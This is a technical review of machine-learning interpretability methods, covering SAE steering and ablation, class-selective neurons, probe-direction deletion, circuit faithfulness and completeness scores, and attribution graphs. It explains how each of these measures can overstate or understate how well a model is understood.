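Steering tests whether a feature can change the model's output. Researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction *v* to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, and check whether the model's text changes as expected. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on any latent presented as meaningful. Ablating it should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency), and its effect should match the concept (specificity).

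Ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines pairs of features that lie in opposite directions along one axis. An encoder that produces only positive values may never activate the latent for one of the two features. Ablating the latent then has no effect, but forcing it to a value with the right sign still moves the feature strongly. This happened in all five such pairs in the audit. Steering can also miss an effect if it is too weak, and *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength needed varies from latent to latent.

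### Class-selective neurons in image networks

The question is older than SAEs. In an image classifier, a neuron looks readable if it responds mainly to one class, such as dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average response to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. It is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe.

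Morcos and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and this rise in loss was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The selectivity index gives a low score to a neuron that carries a little information about many classes, but the results were similar with mutual information, which does count such neurons.

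Ablating neurons in a finished network cannot show whether a network needs to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity.

A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

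| Network and dataset | Class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | Unchanged |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

Networks trained with a penalty on class selectivity could have kept it by spreading it over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those too. A network can therefore classify images well with few class-selective neurons. But the result doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores its class-selective neurons, because the penalty may have led training to a different solution.

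The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that a striking picture of what activates one neuron encourages people to assume, often without testing, that the neuron handles a specific part of the task and is typical of the network.

Other studies found that class-selective neurons do matter. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by a similar measure and removed progressively more of them in that order. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked all the neurons in a network together, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing selective neurons did more damage, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function.

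They attribute the conflict to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in deeper layers tend to be more selective and more redundant. A deep neuron can therefore be more selective than an early one but matter less, even if the more selective neurons matter more within each layer.

Overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in performance on a single class. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2018) on AlexNet, an early image network. Removing the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a class lowered the network's probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, so overall accuracy could stay almost the same.

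The harm from ablating neurons can also depend on when in training it is done. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs, and ablating the most selective neurons did more harm in those first epochs than later. Penalising selectivity from the start of training made the finished network significantly worse, but starting the penalty at the fifth epoch made little difference. The selective neurons that remain in the early and middle layers may therefore be remnants of an early stage of learning.

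Even in the first epochs, though, removing random neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing the most selective ones. The selective neurons mattered more only in the last group of layers, where they did so throughout training. Those layers produce the network's answer, which is a class label. A metric that rewards neurons for predicting the label is therefore a better guide to which neurons the network uses in those layers than in earlier ones.

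### Latents that detect and latents that drive the output

Arad and colleagues found a similar division by depth in language models. Their input and output scores compare the 20 tokens that a latent promotes most with its triggers and with the effect of amplifying it. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest and computed

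*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is *P* with the latent amplified minus *P* without the amplification. If amplifying a latent makes an unlikely token the model's first choice, with a probability of 0.8, the latent scores about 0.8.

Arad and colleagues found that latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. Most latents were near zero on at least one of the two scores, though the team doesn't give a percentage. The few that scored high on both could steer the model in unexpected ways. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

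The output score was useful for choosing latents to steer with. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a latent's set of 20. With only latents that had an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Random selections of the same size brought no significant improvement, and the gain remained in an analysis of only the later layers. But this measure counts the same 20 tokens as the output score, so the two are bound to agree to some extent.

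A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. SAEs had earlier scored poorly on it.

| Steering method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
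| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as nearly a threefold improvement over the published result. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered result. The filtered averages also appear to cover only the latents that passed, while the figures for other methods cover all the concepts, so the filter may have removed some of the harder concepts. Still, choosing latents by what activates them clearly made SAEs look worse at steering than they are.

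These results are evidence against inferring a latent's role from what activates it, but they don't show that latents with high input scores go unused. An early latent that detects the word "primary" can affect the output through later layers without promoting that word. The output score would miss this effect because it covers only 20 particular tokens. Latents in the middle layers, which tended to score low on both measures, may also contribute to intermediate computations that neither score captures.

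### Selective latents with small effects

A latent can track a property almost perfectly and still contribute little to the model's answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on a standard task with prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. For each of the 16 names in the experiment, an SAE trained on these prompts had at least one latent whose average activation was between 30 and 52 when that name was the answer and between 0 and 7 when it was the repeated name.

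Munigety measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The preference averaged 3.77 logits, or odds of about 43 to 1. Ablating a name's latent lowered the preference by an average of 0.67 logits when that name was the answer, cutting the odds to about 22 to 1, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The latents therefore passed the test of specificity, but they failed the test of necessity because the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts with 15 of them ablated at once.

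That last figure is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. The ten most selective latents were each selective for a different name, so ablating 15 together probably removed only one or two that were relevant to any given prompt. A drop of 0.67 logits would rarely reverse a preference of 3.77 logits.

Munigety proposes three regimes for selective latents. In the clean regime, the latent has a large effect. In the selective-but-inert regime, it has no effect because the model uses the information in another form or place. In the intermediate regime, it has a specific but small effect. The latents Munigety tested belong to the intermediate regime, which Munigety suggests is typical of large language models. None of them was selective but inert, so that regime remains a hypothesis in this study.

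Munigety measured each latent's selectivity by dividing its average activation when its name was the answer by its average when that name was the repeated one. The most selective latents tended to have smaller effects.

| Name | Ratio of activations | Fall in preference when ablated (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
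| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

Across ten latents, this ratio had a correlation of −0.56 with the effect. With so few latents, a correlation this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The latent with the lowest ratio, Dan's, also had a small effect. The data don't support ranking latents by selectivity, but they also don't establish that the most selective latents matter least.

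The difference between detecting a name and using it became clearer when Munigety reworded the prompts in the form "it was Tom who handed a book to". The latents still fired strongly for their names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and the effect for Sid's latent fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A description score computed on the new prompts would hardly have changed.

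These results all come from one small model, one template and an SAE with only 1,024 latents. Other work shows that the way researchers choose latents matters a lot. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Ablating the latents with the highest activation did no more damage than ablating the same number at random, so high activation did not indicate importance in this network.

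*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports much larger effects. The researchers selected latents associated with learning from examples in the prompt, set them to zero and added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it could not cause any loss of accuracy. On questions the intact model had answered correctly, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. As a control, they ablated the same number of latents that activated with similar frequency and strength. Selecting latents for a task can evidently find ones the model depends on heavily.

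### Ratings of latents that matter

Marks and colleagues chose latents for their effect on the output and then had people judge whether those latents made sense. Crowdworkers rated components of the small language model Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. If the computation that matters were mostly unreadable, the latents chosen for their effect should have received worse ratings than random ones.

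| What people rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | 32.6 |
| Random latents | 52.8 |
| Latents that affect subject–verb agreement | 62.3 |
| Latents that affect a classifier of professions | 81.5 |

The latents that mattered were rated as more interpretable than random latents in both tasks. This is some of the best evidence that the features a model uses can also be readable, because the researchers did not select the latents for readability.

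People could also use their reading of the latents to predict what ablation would do. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. It learned mostly to detect gender. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. A person then inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%, as good as training on balanced data.

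The choice of tasks probably raised the ratings. People have names for grammatical number, gender and profession, so the latents that influence answers about them are likely to be nameable too. The ratings also leave out the SAE's reconstruction errors, which are part of the same circuits but which nobody can describe. Removing the errors in the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance. The ratings therefore cover only part of the computation behind a few familiar behaviours.

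### Latents that looked like artefacts

Some latents seem unreadable because researchers examine them in the wrong way. Researchers train SAEs so that latents fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to describe from their activations. Many researchers suspected they were training artifacts, and some added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions that an SAE's dense latents represented from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents must therefore reflect something in the model's activations, although this alone doesn't show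 that the model uses it.

They then identified roles for several groups of dense latents, including these:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of many next tokens that begin with the same letter. They made up 20% of the dense latents in one late layer.
- Context-binding latents track whichever topic is current, so they stand for different things in different texts.
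- Some latents regulate how confident the model is in its next-token prediction.

The evidence that the model uses these features is strongest for latents related to confidence. These latents lie in directions that have almost no effect on the output layer, so they barely favour one token over another. But before the output layer, the model rescales its activations by their overall size. A large value in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less certain. Ablating one pair of such latents made the model more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

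They also steered the model towards one of two context-binding latents and had a language model judge which latent's example texts the output resembled more. For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A description score would rate such a latent badly however well researchers understood it, because the scoring method relies on each latent having one fixed meaning.

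The evidence for position latents is weaker because it consists of correlations with distance in the text. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

This work weakens the case that models contain a great deal that people can never understand, because a latent that is hard to interpret from what activates it can still be clear from its effects. It also strengthens the case against the metrics, because alphabet and confidence latents have identifiable functions in the model but would fail a metric based on what activates them. A researcher who removed dense latents to raise the average score would be removing parts of the computation.

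### Why a null result does not prove disuse

Many of the doubts that models use their readable features rest on ablations that had little effect. Such results can mislead when several neurons carry the same property, because ablating one leaves the others in place. Amjad and colleagues therefore removed neurons cumulatively, and they cite work in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

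Other parts of the network can also compensate for an ablated part. Wang and colleagues (2022), who first mapped how GPT-2 small solves the task with names, found backup attention heads that contribute more when researchers disable the main ones. An ablation then measures the network's behavior after it has adjusted, which may not show what the ablated part did before.

A third problem is that the ablation may not have removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests the common practice of training a probe, deleting the probe's direction and measuring the drop in the model's accuracy. Suppose a network stores a binary answer *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read the answer perfectly. If the network reads the second number, its accuracy doesn't change, and a researcher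 may wrongly conclude that it doesn't use *y*. If it reads the first, its accuracy collapses even though *y* is still available.

Jiang found both patterns in small networks that tracked the parity of a string of digits, the order of three shuffled objects, or the depth of nested brackets. When Jiang deleted one direction and retrained the probe, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In one network that tracked brackets, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy on the task by nearly a third, although a new probe still decoded the depth without error.

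Jiang then applied the method that Elazar and colleagues had used on BERT, deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On parity and shuffling, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting all of these directions removed between 78% and 98% of the network's advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and network design. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. This suggests that the network relied on properties that had looked unused when only one direction was deleted.

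On brackets, removing 100 random directions did so much damage that Jiang compared the effects of removing 32 instead. Removing the probe's directions eliminated 83% of one network's advantage over guessing, while removing random ones eliminated 4%. Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on parity. Removing 256 of their 768 directions eliminated 71% and 89% of this advantage when the directions came from the probe, compared with 1–2% when they were random, though a probe could often still recover some of the answer afterwards.

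These tasks are artificial, and the random directions matched the deleted ones in number but not necessarily in how much of the activations' variance they accounted for. But the basic check is easy to run. Munigety, for example, could have trained a probe to read the right name after ablating its latent. If the probe had succeeded, the small effect would be little evidence of whether the model needs to represent the name.

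Steering has a similar weakness. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that an intervention can change the output as if it had changed a feature, while actually working through a normally dormant pathway. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction *can* influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses it.

It is possible to show that a network does not use a feature, but a failed ablation is not enough. In one of Jiang's runs on parity, after 23 directions were deleted, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network still solved the task. So at that layer, the network did not need the answer in any form that a linear probe could read. It may still have held the answer in a nonlinear form, which none of these deletions would remove.

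## Circuit scores and what pruning leaves out

To explain how a model arrives at an answer, and not just which latents affect it, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected components that are supposed to produce a behaviour together. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* treats a model as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries one node's output to another. A node can be as large as an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or as small as a neuron or latent. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), most work on language models defines the circuit for a task as the smallest part of the graph that behaves like the whole model on that task.

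A circuit deliberately leaves out most of the model. Whether this makes the model seem better understood than it is depends on how much the omitted parts matter, which researchers measure with several scores.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how closely a model reduced to the circuit reproduces the full model's output. Researchers overwrite every node outside the circuit, run the model, and compute a task metric *m*, such as its preference for the right verb over the wrong one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) overwrites each node with its average activation over a dataset (mean ablation) and computes

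faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m*(nothing) is the metric with every node ablated. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

Completeness measures whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and apply the same formula. The best score is 0, because removing a complete circuit leaves nothing that can do the task. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be necessary.

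Suppose that a model has two attention heads, A and B, and that either one alone is enough for the right answer.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Completeness (0 is best) | Can it lose a head and still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful although it misses half of the mechanism. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues, in their study of the task with names, removed the same nodes *K* from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives their score as

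incompleteness = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|,

where *F* is performance on the task. If *K* is head A, the first circuit fails and the model still succeeds, so the gap is large.

The scores also depend on what researchers put in place of the missing nodes. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* considers a part of the model whose output is the same nonzero value on every prompt in the task. If a circuit leaves this part out, replacing the part's output with zero is likely to give a very bad faithfulness score. But replacing it with the part's output on another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit can score well while depending on a part it doesn't include.

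*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes this problem in practice. In early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, which uses values from another prompt, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits, though even these were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from any input the explanation treats as equivalent.

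### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between candidate circuits, so how the scores rank circuits matters as well as how high they are. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking on pairs of circuits of equal size. Their main faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's. They compared the ranking with the circuits' behaviour, measured by how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts. For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.

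Researchers ran four automated methods for finding circuits on four tasks in pretrained language models. When they replaced the missing signals with values from other prompts, the circuit that behaved worse had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When they used zeros instead, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%.

With values from other prompts, the circuits that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher behaved only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. On 100 prompts, that is one or two answers, so some of these reversals may be noise. An uninformative score would misrank about half of the pairs, so faithfulness is still a useful guide. The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by editing a known circuit for comparing years, and used zeros instead of values from other prompts. Faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of pairs,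 with an average loss of 25.5 points.

They attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and the new inputs may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which faithfulness ranked the circuits wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals, trying up to 50 different selections of signals for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets.

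This is good evidence that distortion contributes to the selected reversals. It would be stronger with a comparison showing how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also caution that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute on its own.

The paper checks faithfulness against another measure of output, computed by replacing the signals missing from the circuit with signals from other prompts. A circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, so the main result shows that two measures of output disagree, not that faithfulness selects the wrong mechanism. The paper's experiments on partly synthetic models, whose mechanisms are known, come closer to showing that faithfulness does this. In one such model, when zeros replaced the missing signals, edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the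 true mechanism in 72% of comparisons, although their rate of matching the model's answers was 61 percentage points lower. When average activations were used instead of zeros, edited circuits never outscored the true mechanism in that model.

### What error nodes do in a circuit

Circuits made of latents also leave out the residual. Marks and colleagues add it back with error nodes, each holding the residual at one place in the model. They found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement. But an error node counts as one node even though it has as many dimensions as the activations. Marks and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison with circuits of neurons unfair, so they also report faithfulness with error nodes removed.

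They also found that ablating a few latents could eliminate the model's performance on the task even with all the error nodes left in place, so the error nodes were not enough for the task without those latents.

The latents may also depend on the errors. In a preliminary follow-up, researchers rebuilt one of these circuits in Gemma 2 2B, using phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which must be followed by a plural verb. Ablating most of the error nodes on the last token of the phrase reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, while keeping the errors ablated, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to pass through latents that a reader of the circuit could name. The reader would see a latent for plural subjects, for example, but not how the model had computed it.

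The error nodes may have this effect because they contain features that the SAEs missed, or intermediate steps that the model spreads over several layers. They may also just keep the activations close to what later layers normally receive. That last explanation can't easily account for all of their effect, because changing only the error nodes also pushed the model towards the other form of the verb. Nobody has tested whether the effect comes from the linear or the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues distinguished.

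The same follow-up found a problem with averaging faithfulness over prompts. The formula divides by the difference between the metric's values for the full model and the fully ablated model, which is close to zero when the model is unsure of the answer. If the metric is 0.2 for the full model, 0.1 for the fully ablated model and 0.9 for the circuit, faithfulness is 8. A few such prompts can raise the average a lot. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of the total, the average for a circuit of roughly 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The researchers rebuilt the circuit and selected nodes with a method that takes less compute, so these results don't correct Marks and colleagues' published figures.

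### How an attribution graph is built

A circuit in this sense covers a whole task. Anthropic's attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method and test it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. It has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs (the part of each layer that processes one token at a time). Each latent reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
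2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as error nodes. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model.
4. Calculate how strongly each input token, active latent and error node contributes to each later latent and to the output.
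5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", such as one for the word "digital".

Transcoders are convenient because, as Shi and colleagues explain, tracing latents through an ordinary MLP depends on its nonlinearity and on the input. With transcoders and frozen attention, the contributions simply add up. If *a*ₛ is the activity of latent *s*, and *w* is the total weight of the paths from *s* to a later latent *t*, then

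contribution of *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*,

and the sum of all the contributions to *t* is its input before the threshold that decides whether it fires.

The replacement model in step 2 gets the hardest test because it runs without any correction. The largest version, with 10 million latents, had the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy tokens. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes easy tokens. The test also doesn't measure how well the replacement reproduces the original model's mistakes.

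After step 3, the output matches the original exactly, but it would do so with any dictionary, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. The match is therefore no evidence that the dictionary is good. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. Error nodes contribute to other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher can't trace an answer back any further than an error node.

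### What the graph scores count

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute size of every contribution, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. This score differs from the completeness of a circuit, and here a high score is good.

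For one prompt about examiner interviews that ends in "telephone", the paper gives these scores for the cross-layer transcoder and ordinary transcoders trained on each layer separately.

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness score but very different replacement scores. A difference in path length can produce this result. If error nodes supply 20% of the input to every node, completeness is 0.80 for paths of any length. But replacement, the share of influence that avoids error nodes, is 0.8² = 0.64 over two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 over four. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths. On another prompt, their average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

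Shorter paths are easier to read and raise the replacement score, but they can hide steps that the model takes. On a prompt containing an analogy about capitals, separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a few early latents. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model uses such a chain, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it. The simpler graph would then score higher despite being less accurate.

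The scores can be higher in other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which trains cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

Pruning lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and edges about 500-fold, with a 20% loss of explained behaviour. The paper shows this trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

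| Share of influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27 most influential nodes already give a completeness of 0.58, while going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.04. Pruning mostly removes many small contributions that matter together but would each explain little. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default threshold as arbitrary. They chose it by hand to keep the important paths while leaving the graph readable.

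Even 55 nodes are too many for a simple diagram, so the paper's diagrams show a smaller selection. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these diagrams because they leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as latents that detect a maths problem. The version that readers are most likely to remember therefore has no coverage score. One could be calculated, since *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores that credit only influence from latents that belong to a group.

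Latents with wrong labels also count fully toward the scores. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check labels, because they can run every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when they worked from example texts alone. For instance, they had mistaken a latent that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as different degrees of refusal.

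The scores also don't account for what a graph leaves out by treating attention patterns as fixed, so a graph can have few errors and still omit the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. Its graph traced the answer to the letter B next to the correct date, but didn't show how the model identified that date as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

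### Multiplying the shares

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reports "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

| Share | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a usable graph | 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team's own prompts |
| Influence that reaches the output without errors | 0.61 | One graph for the 18-layer model |
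| Explained behaviour kept after pruning | 0.80 | Typical figure for pruned graphs |

The product is 0.25 × 0.61 × 0.80 = 0.12. For a prompt with a usable graph, it is 0.61 × 0.80 = 0.49.

This calculation does not show that people understand 12% of the model. The two shares come from different models and have different denominators, and Lindsey and colleagues call the first difficult to quantify precisely. Multiplying them also assumes they are unrelated, but prompts with usable graphs probably have fewer errors than average. If the 0.61 comes from a graph that was already pruned, the calculation counts part of the pruning loss twice. It also treats the other three quarters of prompts as complete failures, although their graphs may explain something.

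The product would be lower if it also accounted for attention patterns, wrong labels and the selection of nodes for the final diagram. The 0.61 may also be too high for the larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer transcoder. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that several reasonable-looking shares can multiply to a small one, and that quoting only the highest would give a very different impression.

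### Visible errors and interventions

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, drawn from a biased sample, and say that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They think including error nodes in their graphs gives a more precise sense of how incomplete an explanation is.

One of the failures Ameisen and colleagues report supports this defence. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph did not explain the refusal, but the error nodes made that gap visible. The example is also a warning, because unusual inputs like this one are important for safety and are where a dictionary is likely to do worst.

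The other part of the defence is that researchers test the graphs on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph suggests that it first identifies the state as Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Texas and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects. This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, though the graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

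Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every latent in them for 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation. One layer after a change, the original model and its replacement had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, making predictions less reliable there.

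Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The method holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. Switching latents off often did not change the answer, so researchers had to push them to negative values. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

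Interventions can confirm that a path in the graph matters, but they don't show how much of the computation runs elsewhere. Researchers choose what to test by looking at the graph, so they are unlikely to test a step hidden in an error node or an attention pattern.
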